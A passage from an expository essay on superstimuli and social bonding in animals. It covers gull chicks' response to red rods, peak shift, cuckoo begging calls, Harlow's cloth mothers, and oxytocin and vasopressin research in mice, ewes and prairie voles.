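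Tinbergen's first experiment with gulls used models whose yellow bills had patches of various colours. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red. He blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others and so given the chicks more chance to lose interest in it. He later adjusted the data, and eventually described an experiment that he never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

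Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that they somehow ended up with ten Cate, who noticed that the sheets did not match the published accounts. Ten Cate told a reporter, whose article appears in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, that the changes from one paper to the next were minor but added up to a large one.

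*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes two experiments with replicas of Tinbergen's original models. In the first, the researchers showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had. It again did not come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. In the second, they showed all the models equally often. The red-patched model now came first, and the ranking of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen was therefore right that chicks prefer the red patch, although he never did the experiment he reported.

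Tinbergen and Perdeck described the red rod in 1950. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it on the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the herring gull. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator, had never seen an adult, and were on average 23 hours old. In 30 seconds they pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod, about 27 percent more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a cardboard head in profile.

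Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. To test this, Ross-Smith included a cardboard head drawn from underneath. It got 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile, so the explanation is probably wrong. The explanation also does not account for the white rings, which greatly increase pecking. When Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a choice between a plain red strip and one with three narrow white stripes, they pecked the striped one 13.6 times on average and the plain one once.

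The rod may look like food to the chicks. Worms and small fish are often long, reddish and ringed, and Ross-Smith's chicks tended to choose food items that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. Other researchers had noticed that chicks called to realistic heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If the chicks treat the rod as a worm, they aren't responding to it as an exaggerated parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

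### Two routes to a superstimulus

An animal can inherit a preference for something more extreme than anything in nature, because natural selection acts only on responses to things its ancestors encountered. Suppose a chick pecks more the more strongly red contrasts with its surroundings. Biologists call such a preference open-ended, meaning that the response keeps growing as the feature becomes more extreme. If the parent's bill has the strongest contrast in the nest, the chick will peck mostly at the bill. It would peck even more at a painted knitting needle with stronger contrast, but wild chicks never have to choose between the two.

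Real preferences may have limits. Ross-Smith, who did use painted knitting needles, tested 54 chicks with rods from 1 to 12 mm thick. The chicks pecked most at the 3 mm and 4.5 mm rods, about 18.6 times in 30 seconds. The thinnest rod got 13.3 pecks and the thickest 15.7.

Learning can also produce a superstimulus, through a process called peak shift. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it responds most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in the 1930s that the animal learns a tendency to respond to the rewarded stimulus and a tendency not to respond to the other. Both tendencies spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's response to any of them is the first tendency minus the second.

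For example, imagine a chick that gets food from a bill 50 mm long and nothing from a bill 40 mm long. Let s be the length of a bill in millimetres. The food creates a tendency to peck, which has a strength of 100 at 50 mm and falls away on both sides in a bell-shaped curve. The lack of food creates a tendency to hold back, with a strength of 60 at 40 mm and a curve of the same width. If each curve has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the chick's response is

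R(s) = 100·exp(−(s − 50)²/200) − 60·exp(−(s − 40)²/200)

| Bill length (mm) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 45 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 50 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 53.5 | 94 | 24 | 70 |
| 55 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 60 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 70 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The chick responds most strongly to a bill about 53.5 mm long, a length it has never seen. The first curve is nearly flat around its top, so the tendency to peck falls by only 6 points between 50 and 53.5 mm. The second curve is steep there, so the tendency to hold back falls by 12 points. Without the unrewarded bill, the peak would have stayed at 50 mm.

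Peak shift produces a preference for only limited exaggeration. In this example, a 60 mm bill gets a weaker response than the familiar 50 mm one, and a 100 mm bill would get almost none. A chick that always preferred longer bills would respond most to the 100 mm bill.

Peak shift can't explain why the incubator chicks preferred the rod, since they had had no chance to learn which bills bring food. It is a more plausible explanation in experienced animals. Some biologists think peak shift leads birds that have imprinted on their parents to prefer mates with exaggerated versions of the parents' features. Ross-Smith suggests placing inherited and learned biases on a continuum, because in both cases an animal extends an existing response to something new. But an inherited bias can favour a new feature, whereas peak shift can only exaggerate one the animal has already learned about.

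### A cuckoo chick that sounds like a brood

A young cuckoo gets rid of the other chicks in its foster parents' nest. It then needs roughly as much food as the whole brood would have eaten. Reed warblers bring that much, even though they have only one chick to feed and it looks very different from their own.

In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble at the University of Cambridge showed that a cuckoo chick's call prompts its warbler hosts to bring it extra food. Times Higher Education reports that they replaced the warblers' brood with a single blackbird chick, and the parents brought it one chick's share of food. When the researchers added a recording of a cuckoo chick, the parents brought the blackbird enough for a whole brood. The cuckoo's rapid "si-si-si" sounds like several chicks begging at once. *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour*,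 a commentary on the study, describes this brood-like call as the necessary and sufficient stimulus for getting the cuckoo the food it needs.

Using a blackbird was a good control because it kept the sound of a cuckoo but removed its appearance. In an ordinary nest, the amount of begging is a useful guide to how much food the chicks need, and the parents kept following it even when they could see that there was only one chick. Unlike the red rod, the call doesn't have to be more extreme than a natural cue, since a cuckoo that sounds exactly like a normal brood gets as much food as a normal brood would.

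### Cloth mothers and soft toys

In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated rhesus monkeys from their mothers at birth and gave them two artificial ones. The University of Queensland's *Viral monkey, his plushie and 70-year-old experiment* (2026) describes one as a wire frame with a feeder for food and drink, and the other as covered in terry towelling, with neither. The infants clung to the cloth mother.

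Harlow's infant monkeys were drawn more strongly to a soft surface they could hold than to a source of milk. Behaviourism, the leading school of psychology at the time, would have predicted the opposite. According to Scientific American, behaviourists thought babies became attached to whoever provided biological necessities such as food and shelter. Harlow concluded that babies also need care, love and kindness, though the cloth figure gave the infants a soft surface to hold rather than kindness.

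Something similar may happen in mothers. In September 2022 Margaret Livingstone, the Harvard neurobiologist whose team had raised macaques without letting them see faces, reported that macaque mothers without their infants had bonded with soft toys. The report covers eight observations of five mothers over ten years, according to Harvard Medical School's *Mother's Love*. All had recently given birth, and they treated the toys much as macaque mothers normally treat a baby. Livingstone suggested that mothers bond with an infant more because of its soft texture than because of how it looks or sounds.

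This is a lot to conclude from five animals. The observations arose during research on how infants learn to see, and Livingstone had not expected to publish on maternal bonding. A proper test of texture would offer many mothers objects that differ in softness but match in size, shape and weight. Hormones around birth may also matter, in which case a toy might have no effect a few months later. And a mother may carry a toy because she finds it comforting to hold, not because she mistakes it for a baby.

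More than 250 scientists signed a letter asking PNAS, the journal that published the report, to retract it on ethical grounds. In *Baby Monkeys Need Their Mothers*, the animal rights group PETA condemns Livingstone for taking infants from their mothers at birth, and for vision experiments in which PETA says some infants had their eyes sewn shut for a year. The separations are also a scientific problem, because a distressed mother in a cage may accept an object that a mother living in a troop would ignore.

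### Exaggerated infant faces

Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults find babies cute, and want to look after them, because of features such as a large head, a round face and big eyes. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this by editing photographs of real infants to exaggerate or reduce these features, for instance by making the face rounder or narrower and the forehead higher or lower. The 122 students who rated the photographs found the exaggerated faces cuter than the unedited ones, and said they felt more motivated to take care of those babies.

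In a separate brain-imaging study, the same group showed such faces to 16 women who had never had children. Faces with more exaggerated features produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens. This is better evidence about reward than the gull experiments, because pecking could be a reflex that the chick doesn't find rewarding. But many things besides pleasure can activate the nucleus accumbens, and feeling motivated to look after a baby in a photograph is very different from looking after a real one.

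These results also don't show that the preference is innate. Adults have had decades of practice at telling babies from older people. If they have learned to respond warmly to babies and less warmly to adults, peak shift would make them respond most strongly to a face slightly more babyish than a real baby's. A study of adults can't easily distinguish this learned preference from an inherited one.

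### Knowing that a doll is a doll

In most of these cases, an animal responds to a cue without getting the outcome that made the response useful in evolution. The chick gets no food from the rod, and the warblers raise a cuckoo that doesn't carry their genes. Redness, rapid calls and softness are simple sensory cues, and Turner's argument allows inborn detectors for such cues.

An innate response to big eyes and soft skin doesn't imply that a parent who loves a child really just loves those features, because experience can change which things trigger a response. Tinbergen's 1948 review describes Seitz's experiments on a species of cichlid fish. A male raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, but males raised normally never courted any model, however lifelike. The isolated male did attack the same crude dummies that normal males attacked. This is only one fish, but it suggests that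 experience can refine one innate response without changing another.

Gull chicks seem to learn quickly too. Ross-Smith found that among chicks hatched in the wild, the lightest, and so probably the youngest, were attracted to flat cardboard heads. Heavier chicks pecked less at these and more at solid models and real heads. They had spent longer with their parents, which may be why the more realistic heads attracted them.

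People can know that a doll is a doll, but whether this knowledge changes what they value depends on the signals they learn from. One of Byrnes's predictors might have two input features, one for a baby-like face and one for "this is a doll". A real baby activates only the first, while a doll activates both. If the innate circuitry responds to both faces with a signal of 1, the weights settle at 1 for the face feature and 0 for the doll feature. The predictor then predicts the same reward for a doll as for a baby, even though the person knows the difference.

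Suppose the innate circuitry also responds to warmth, movement and smiles. A baby might produce a signal of 1 and a doll only 0.3. The weight on the face again settles at 1, but the weight on "doll" settles at −0.7, so the forecast for a doll is 0.3. The person has learned to care less about dolls, even though every signal the predictor learned from came from simple cues.

Parents would not swap a baby for a doll with bigger eyes, but this doesn't show whether they value the child or the cues, because a baby provides many cues that a doll lacks. A better example of valuing the child is a parent who buys life insurance. The parent will not be there when it pays out, so no smile or hug can follow from it. On Byrnes's account, the thought of the child being looked after can activate the predictors by itself, which makes the plan attractive now. None of the experiments with rods, recordings and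 soft toys could detect a value of this kind, because they measured how animals reacted to a cue in front of them.

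## Mice, sheep and voles: oxytocin, vasopressin and bonds with particular individuals

A red rod can make a gull chick peck because any object with the right cue triggers pecking, whereas a bond depends on recognizing one particular individual. A ewe feeds her own lamb and drives off another of the same age and breed. A prairie vole that has mated prefers to huddle with its partner rather than with a stranger of the partner's sex. Genes cannot specify the smell of one particular lamb or vole, so the animal has to learn which individual to bond with.

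Most research on how animals bond with particular individuals concerns oxytocin and vasopressin, two similar signalling molecules made by neurons in the hypothalamus. Oxytocin in the blood makes the womb contract during birth and releases milk during nursing. It also acts in the brain, where it affects how animals respond to each other. Innate circuitry controls when these neurons fire, but what the animal learns then depends on which individual is present.

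### Virgin mice learn to answer a pup's call

A mouse pup outside its nest makes distress calls too high for people to hear, and its mother carries it back. Virgin females that have never lived with pups mostly ignore the calls, but many begin to retrieve pups after a few days of living with a mother and her litter. In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015) tested whether oxytocin speeds up this change. They excluded the roughly 30 percent of virgins that already retrieved pups or attacked them, and housed the rest with a mother and her litter. In each test, a virgin had ten two-minute chances to carry a pup back to the nest from the opposite corner of an arena.

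Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 virgins injected with oxytocin had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of the 27 given salt water. Most of the salt-water group needed at least two days. Other virgins that lived alone and met pups only during tests learned more slowly. After six days, 9 of the 19 given oxytocin were retrieving pups, compared with 2 of the 16 given salt water. Oxytocin could therefore help a female learn to retrieve pups even without a mother to copy.

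The team traced part of the effect to the left auditory cortex. When they temporarily silenced it in experienced females, the share of pups retrieved fell from 97 to 49 percent. Silencing the right side had no significant effect, but they tested only five animals. Of 16 virgins given oxytocin directly into the left auditory cortex, 12 retrieved pups within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 given salt water.

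Once a female had learned to retrieve pups, she seemed to need the oxytocin signal much less. All 11 experienced females still retrieved pups after receiving a drug that blocked oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex. However, their success rates fell somewhat, from 96 to 80 percent with one of the drugs used, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

Marlin and colleagues also recorded from neurons in anaesthetised mice while playing pup calls. The calls typically raised firing above background by 2.1 standard deviations in mothers, 2.0 in experienced virgins and 0.2 in inexperienced virgins. Pure tones produced similar responses in all three groups, so the experienced animals were not simply more responsive to sound.

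The change came from the timing of the neurons' inputs. Each neuron receives excitatory input, which makes it more likely to fire, and inhibitory input, which makes it less likely. During a call, the two inputs rose and fell at different times in inexperienced females but together in mothers, so the mothers' neurons fired reliably at the same points in the call each time.

The researchers produced this change in a virgin by playing calls for three to five minutes while applying oxytocin to the cortex. Inhibition dropped within seconds, and excitatory responses to the calls grew over the following minutes. Inhibition then recovered and came to match excitation over about an hour. The neurons responded more strongly almost at once, but their timing became precise only after that hour. The change lasted for at least the three hours of recording.

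Some sensitivity to pup calls exists before any of this. Each call is a series of short syllables. Schiavo and colleagues (2020), in *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior*, examined how neurons respond to the rhythm of these syllables. In virgins with no experience of pups, the auditory cortex was narrowly tuned to the most typical rhythms. In experienced females it responded to a wider range, which is useful because pups' calls vary. This combination resembles the one in newly hatched chicks. However, every mouse in these experiments grew up in a litter, so hearing their littermates early in life may have contributed to the sensitivity that looks innate.

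### Is the cortex learning that pups matter?

These results suggest a possible theory of how a fixed signal attaches to a learned concept. Steven Byrnes writes in *On oxytocin-sensitive neurons in auditory cortex* that he loved this theory at first but then rejected it. In the theory, oxytocin arrives while a pup is calling and marks whichever neurons are active, and from then on those neurons would signal to the hypothalamus that a pup is in trouble. But the neurons with oxytocin receptors are interneurons, which connect only to nearby neurons. They can't send signals to the hypothalamus, so there would be little point in marking them.

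Byrnes thinks oxytocin instead makes a mother more attentive to all sounds. A mother with a nest full of babies has to notice rustling that a solitary mouse could mostly ignore, because the solitary mouse can run from danger. Any link between pup calls and motivation would then form elsewhere, probably in the amygdala, the striatum or the prefrontal cortex.

General alertness does not explain why the recordings showed a lasting change for pup calls and not for tones, especially in animals under anaesthetic. But Byrnes is right that a clearer response in the auditory cortex is not the same as caring about pups. In his terms, the experiment improved one of a predictor's input features, but did not show that any predictor had learned to give that feature more weight.

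He also criticises the 12-hour cutoff, which he suspects the team chose after seeing the data, though he thinks the effect is probably real. A later experiment supports that view. In *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling*, researchers put an inactive form of oxytocin in the left auditory cortex of virgin females and used light to activate it in one group. More of these females began retrieving within 12 hours than in the group whose light stayed off. The 12-hour cutoff was already in the literature, so the researchers could not have chosen it to fit the new data.

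A June 2026 preprint, *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (McRae, Ferguson and colleagues), suggests that mice can retrieve pups without being drawn to their calls. It compared mothers with virgins that had spent three to six days with a mother and litter. The two groups retrieved pups equally well and equally fast. The team then put each mouse in an arena that had never held pups or their bedding, with one speaker playing pup calls and another playing white noise. In the first two minutes, the mothers preferred the pup calls. The virgins showed no significant preference, whether or not they had spent time with a litter.

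Marlin and colleagues found nearly identical cortical responses in mothers and experienced virgins, so the difference in preference probably arises elsewhere. The virgins may have learned what to do with a pup without coming to find its call attractive. They may also have needed to smell pups before they would respond to the sound. McRae and colleagues describe the mothers' behaviour as innate and the virgins' as learned, but the mothers had each raised two litters, so they had far more practice as well as a different hormonal history. Even the mothers' preference disappeared when the test lasted ten minutes.

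### How a cry triggers oxytocin

To act as a teaching signal, oxytocin must be released at the right time. Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries*, recorded from oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus of awake mouse mothers. When they played 15 to 18 pup distress calls over 30 to 40 seconds, the neurons' average firing rate rose from 2.9 to 5.0 spikes a second, while other neurons in the same area showed no significant change. Pure tones, adult calls and artificial sweeps resembling pup calls had no effect.

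The extra firing began some time after the first call, and activity across the whole population of oxytocin neurons had clearly increased by about 25 seconds after the calls started. The signal reaches these neurons from a small part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This part gets most of its sound input from the midbrain and some from the auditory cortex. Each burst of input is too weak to make an oxytocin neuron fire, but when a pup keeps calling, repeated bursts reduce the inhibition that normally holds the neuron back, and it then stays more active for some time.

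This circuit releases oxytocin into the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region containing many of the dopamine neurons involved in reward. When the researchers silenced the thalamic cells that feed the oxytocin neurons, pup calls no longer triggered oxytocin release there, and mothers lost their preference for a speaker playing the calls. They still retrieved real pups, but less reliably after the first five trials, so the circuit seems to matter more for sustaining a mother's response than for starting it. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the ventral tegmental area also reduced retrieval.

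This circuit connects a distress call to the reward system, mostly by a route that bypasses the cortex. Byrnes doubted that oxytocin marks the call partly because he had found no good evidence of an oxytocin surge when pups call, and the circuit weakens that reason. But oxytocin neurons in virgins do not respond to pup calls, so the circuit cannot explain how a virgin starts to learn.

In a virgin female mouse, living in the nest with a mother and her pups may trigger oxytocin release. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* (2021) found that certain events during co-housing activated virgins' oxytocin neurons at times when abandoned pups would be calling. The calls and the oxytocin would then coincide even though neither caused the other, which is the kind of pairing a predictor needs. Over the next few days, the virgin's left auditory cortex responded more and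 more strongly to calls, until the day she first retrieved a pup.

In mice, at least, the start of mothering seems to depend on oxytocin. In *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset*, Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) note that mouse mothers without the oxytocin receptor abandon their first litters. The researchers attribute this to the failure of a switch that normally turns pups from unpleasant to attractive. But the switch applies to pups in general, and mouse mothers will retrieve other females' pups, so pup retrieval cannot show how an animal comes to value one individual.

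### How a ewe learns the smell of her lamb

Sheep live in flocks where many ewes give birth at about the same time, and their lambs can walk within hours. A ewe that fed any lamb that approached would soon run short of milk for her own. A ewe therefore learns her lamb's smell in the first two to four hours after birth, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*. After that she rejects all other lambs. She can recognise the smell only within about 25 centimetres, and she checks it by sniffing under the lamb's tail as it stands alongside her, facing the other way.

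A ewe must find a newborn lamb attractive enough to approach before she can learn to recognize it. What first attracts her is the amniotic fluid that covers every newborn. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved in the processing of socially relevant chemosignals in ungulates* reports that ewes avoid this fluid throughout pregnancy and become strongly attracted to it around the time they give birth. They prefer a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one. Washing newborn lambs often disrupts mothering, especially in ewes that have not given birth before.

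The change is in how ewes respond to the fluid itself, and it doesn't require a lamb. In one test, ewes chose between two food troughs, one containing amniotic fluid. After researchers destroyed some ewes' sense of smell with zinc sulphate, those ewes neither avoided the trough with the fluid nor clearly preferred it. Cutting the nerve from the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell that many animals use to detect chemical signals from each other, made no difference to ewes' choices.

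Birth triggers the switch by stretching the cervix. Nerves carry this signal to the hypothalamus, which releases oxytocin into the blood and the brain. In 1983 Barry Keverne and colleagues imitated this in ewes that were not pregnant by giving them the hormones of late pregnancy and then stimulating the vagina and cervix by hand for five minutes. The ewes began to mother a newborn lamb almost immediately. The same treatment also led some ewes that had recently given birth to accept a second, unfamiliar lamb. Keith Kendrick, Keverne and a colleague later produced maternal behaviour in hormone-treated ewes by infusing oxytocin into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain.

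Kendrick and colleagues recorded from the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smell, and found that part of the memory forms there. Before the ewes gave birth, cells in the bulb responded mainly to food. Afterwards, many more responded to lambs, and a minority responded more strongly to the ewe's own lamb than to others. *Mother–Young Bonding* reports that oxytocin acts in the bulb to make mothers less aggressive towards newborns, and that noradrenaline, another signalling molecule, reaches the bulb from the brainstem.

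The inborn and learned parts of a bond are unusually easy to tell apart in ewes. Genes can specify a response to amniotic fluid because the fluid is much the same on every lamb. They can also specify that pressure on the cervix releases oxytocin. Neither response identifies a particular lamb, but in nature the newborn that a ewe licks just after giving birth is nearly always hers. The responses therefore usually bond her to her own lamb, even though her genes don't specify how it smells. They can also bond her to another ewe's lamb if an experimenter applies pressure to her cervix again while that lamb is present.

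### From mating to a lasting preference in voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs, share a nest and raise young together. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding in male prairie voles* (2024) defines a pair bond by behavior: partners seek out each other's company, attack strangers, mate mostly but not only with each other, and become distressed when separated.

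Researchers usually measure the first of these with the partner preference test. They put the vole in the middle of an arena, with its partner in one side chamber and an unfamiliar vole in the other, and record how long it spends beside each over about three hours. The stranger is the same sex as the partner and has the same general smell, so a consistent preference means that the vole has learned something about its partner as an individual. The test doesn't show what the vole finds good about its partner, and fear of strangers could produce a similar score.

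The bond usually begins with courtship and repeated mating, though voles can also form one by living together without mating. During mating, dopamine activity rises in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that also receives oxytocin from the hypothalamus and signals from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Meanwhile the vole is smelling and touching a particular partner, so its brain is processing information about that partner when the dopamine and oxytocin arrive.

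Dopamine acts on two main types of receptor, D1 and D2, which have different roles in the bond. *The Prairie Vole Model of Pair-Bonding and Its Sensitivity to Addictive Substances* reports that activating D2 receptors is necessary and sufficient for a partner preference to form in either sex. Afterwards the accumbens produces more D1 receptors, which *Selectivity and Sociality* links to maintenance of the bond. These receptors seem to help maintain it partly by making the vole hostile to other voles. The same paper reports that blocking one type of opioid receptor in the accumbens abolishes bonded voles' aggression towards strangers.

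Oxytocin and vasopressin contribute somewhat differently in females and males. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) reports that infusing oxytocin into the brain makes females prefer a partner, and that a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevents this preference. In males, blocking the main vasopressin receptor, V1a, before mating can prevent both the partner preference and the usual attacks on strangers. The effect of vasopressin depends partly on the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens.

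Related species that do not form pairs have the same molecules but a different distribution of receptors. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward-related areas than montane voles do (*Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, 2026). In montane voles, the receptors are concentrated in areas that control sexual behaviour more directly. Mating would release oxytocin in both species, but much of it would act where the brain learns about reward only in prairie voles.

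In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues tested the effect of receptor location in the meadow vole, another species that does not form pairs. They used a virus to add V1a receptors to the lower forebrain of males, around the ventral pallidum. These males showed a much stronger preference for a familiar female than untreated meadow voles did. Adding one gene in one part of the brain had shifted the behaviour of a promiscuous species towards that of a monogamous one. The virus could not have supplied any information about the female, so the voles must already have been able to recognise individuals. They gained a stronger connection between recognising a particular female and wanting to be near her.

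In 2017, Elizabeth Amadei and colleagues examined an earlier step by recording from the prefrontal cortex and the accumbens of female prairie voles while each got to know a male. In some females, prefrontal activity influenced accumbens activity more strongly, especially after the first mating, and these females began huddling with the male sooner. The team then used light pulses to activate the pathway rhythmically while females were near a male they could not mate with. These females later preferred that male to a stranger.

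The light pulses carried no information about any male, so the female had to identify him with her own senses. The experiment is therefore a good demonstration that a signal with no content of its own can bias an animal towards whoever is present. It does not show that the stimulation produced a full bond, which would include distress at separation and attacks on strangers.

### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

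In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues concluded that voles can form pair bonds and act as parents without the oxytocin receptor. The drug experiments had made oxytocin look essential to pair bonding by 2020. The team used gene editing to create three separate lines of prairie vole without a working receptor. Males and females from these lines still preferred their mates to strangers in more than one version of the test. Mothers gave birth, nursed their pups and raised them, unlike the mice that abandon their first litters.

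The result is hard to dismiss, because three independent lines are unlikely to share the same accidental mutation elsewhere in the genome. But it doesn't prove the earlier experiments wrong, because a drug blocks the receptor for a few hours in an adult whose brain developed with it, while a mutant has never had it. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (2022) notes that the receptor is active in rats and mice by the twelfth day of embryonic development. It may therefore help build the circuits that adults use. A brain that develops without the receptor could rely more on vasopressin, which acts on similar receptors, or on dopamine alone.

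Researchers have disrupted pair bonding without a drug, by reducing production of the oxytocin receptor in the accumbens alone. So although some of the drugs may also have blocked vasopressin receptors, that cannot be the whole explanation of their effect on bonding.

Later experiments found that the mutants' bonds are not entirely normal. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which mutants took longer to develop a partner preference and were friendlier to strangers. For their own study, they measured activity in the accumbens through an implanted optical fibre as voles met, mated and were later tested.

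When they first met a new male, females without the receptor spent less time with him than normal females did. But six hours later, they preferred him to a stranger as strongly as normal females did. Normal females need at least about six hours to bond, so this experiment found no delay in females. The mutants were also less likely than normal females to enter the stranger's chamber, which does not fit the idea that losing the receptor simply makes voles friendlier.

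The males differed more. After five days with a female, all ten normal males clearly preferred her. Of the nine mutants, five clearly preferred their partner, three clearly preferred the stranger, and one showed no clear preference. In the males that preferred their partner, whether or not they had the receptor, the accumbens was more active during contact with her than with the stranger. In the three that preferred the stranger, it responded about equally to both females.

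Mutant males that spent more of their first half-hour of contact huddling tended to prefer the stranger later, while those that spent more of it sniffing under the female's tail tended to prefer her. Sniffing is how a vole would learn a partner's smell, so perhaps the males that huddled more had learned less about her. But this pattern comes from about seven animals and could easily be chance.

Prairie voles form friendships, in which they prefer familiar companions of their own sex. These may depend on the oxytocin receptor more than pair bonds do, because friendships don't involve mating, a strong source of dopamine that could make up for a missing oxytocin signal. In 2025 Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues found that normal voles formed such a preference within about a day, whereas those without the receptor took up to a week. When several voles could mix freely, the mutants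 also stayed less close to the companions they knew.

In most of the mutants, the accumbens came to respond more to one individual without any signal through the oxytocin receptor, so that signal cannot be necessary for a partner to become valuable. The receptor seems to make this happen faster and more reliably, at least in males and between friends.

### Binding value to one individual

Ewes and voles form bonds through a similar sequence of events. A physical event, such as birth or mating, causes innate circuitry to release signals. For a limited time, these signals make it easier for the brain to learn, and the individual that the animal is smelling, hearing or touching becomes valuable to it. Oxytocin is one of these signals, but others can have the same effect. Pup retrieval in mice develops in a similar way, except that the mouse learns about a type of sound instead of an individual.

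The learning rule from the spider example shows why value might attach to more than one individual. Suppose a female vole's learned model has one feature for "male vole" and another for her partner's smell. Mating sends an innate signal of 1, both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. Both features are active when she mates, so after one mating each has a weight of 0.5. The forecast is now 1 for her partner and 0.5 for any other male, because the "male vole" feature is active for him too.

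| Encounter | Features (male, partner's smell) | Signal | Forecast | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating with partner | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Uneventful meeting with a stranger | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) |
| Mating with partner | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | (0.375, 0.625) |
| Uneventful meeting with a stranger | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.375 | (0.1875, 0.625) |

She would already pass a partner preference test after the first mating, since her partner scores 1 and a stranger scores 0.5. But she would still find strangers fairly attractive. If she goes on meeting strangers and nothing good happens, the weight for "male" moves towards 0 and the weight for her partner's smell moves towards 1, so only her partner remains attractive.

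Laboratory voles seldom meet strangers between pairing and testing, yet they often attack a stranger when they meet one. The rule can reduce a stranger's value to zero but cannot make him unpleasant, so rejection probably needs a separate process, possibly the later increase in D1 receptors. Two processes would also explain why some mutant males still preferred a stranger after five days with a partner.

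The ewe avoids much of the problem because of where in her brain the learning happens. If oxytocin and noradrenaline strengthen responses to one lamb's smell within the olfactory bulb, the change is confined to features that differ between lambs, and the response to a broad feature such as "small woolly animal" is not strengthened. Innate wiring cannot specify which smell the ewe should learn, but it contributes to selectivity by sending the learning signal to a part of the brain that represents individual smells.

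A limited period of learning also protects the bond. The learning rate is close to zero after the first few hours, so later lambs cannot easily replace the first. But a mistake made during those hours is also hard to correct. A similar period in monkeys might help explain the macaque mothers that bonded with soft toys.

### Evidence in people

Parts of this sequence occur in humans. Valtcheva and colleagues note that most nursing mothers respond to a baby's cries with more activity in the hypothalamus and a rise in oxytocin in the blood, and that some release milk. Mah and colleagues gave mothers with postnatal depression a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo, in an experiment described in *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness*. The mothers rated recorded cries as more urgent after oxytocin. This resembles the mouse results on attention to calls, but rating a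 recorded cry as urgent does not show love for the baby who made it.

The evidence on reward is less direct. *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect in the context of social relationships* lists a study in which people deeply in love looked at photographs of their partner and of a friend. The partner's face produced more activity in the caudate nucleus and the putamen, parts of the striatum close to the accumbens. So a learned identity can engage reward-related areas in people too, but because the participants were already in love, the scans cannot show how this response developed. Scans of titi monkeys, which also form pairs, are a reason for caution, since they found more activity in the accumbens of paired males in some comparisons and less in others.

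Humans also form bonds without the birth or mating that starts them in sheep and voles, as adoptive parents and close friends do. Touch, play or repeated company might release enough of the same signals over a longer time, which would be consistent with voles bonding without mating and forming friendships. To test this, researchers would have to change oxytocin or dopamine signalling while two strangers got to know each other, and see whether the change affected their preference for each other over someone else. The human studies described here instead began with mothers responding to recordings or with couples who had already bonded.

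## Rats and mice that react to another's distress

A prairie vole can prefer its partner's company without minding when the partner is in pain. To find out whether rodents mind another's distress, researchers shock or trap one rat or mouse and watch how a second one reacts.

Discussions of empathy often fail to distinguish four ways an animal might react to another's distress. It might become afraid because the other is, which researchers call emotional contagion. It might find the other's distress unpleasant and give something up to avoid it. It might act to end the distress. Or it might act for the other's sake, rather than to calm itself or gain something. A rat may freeze when its neighbour squeals only because it is preparing for danger, and it may free a neighbour only because it wants company.

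Emotional contagion has the most evidence of the four. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2023) reviews experiments in which rats and mice freeze while another animal receives shocks. Mice with stomach pain also writhe more when the mouse beside them is in pain. The observers don't simply copy movements. Rats watching a shocked rat don't jump as it does, and observers may hide instead of freezing if they have somewhere to go.

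Keysers and Gazzola argue that contagion evolved largely because it benefits the observer, which gets an early warning of danger from another animal's fear. When researchers reactivated neurons that had responded to another rat's shocks, the observer defended itself even though it was alone. So contagion on its own is weak evidence that an animal cares about others.

### Levers that shock a neighbour

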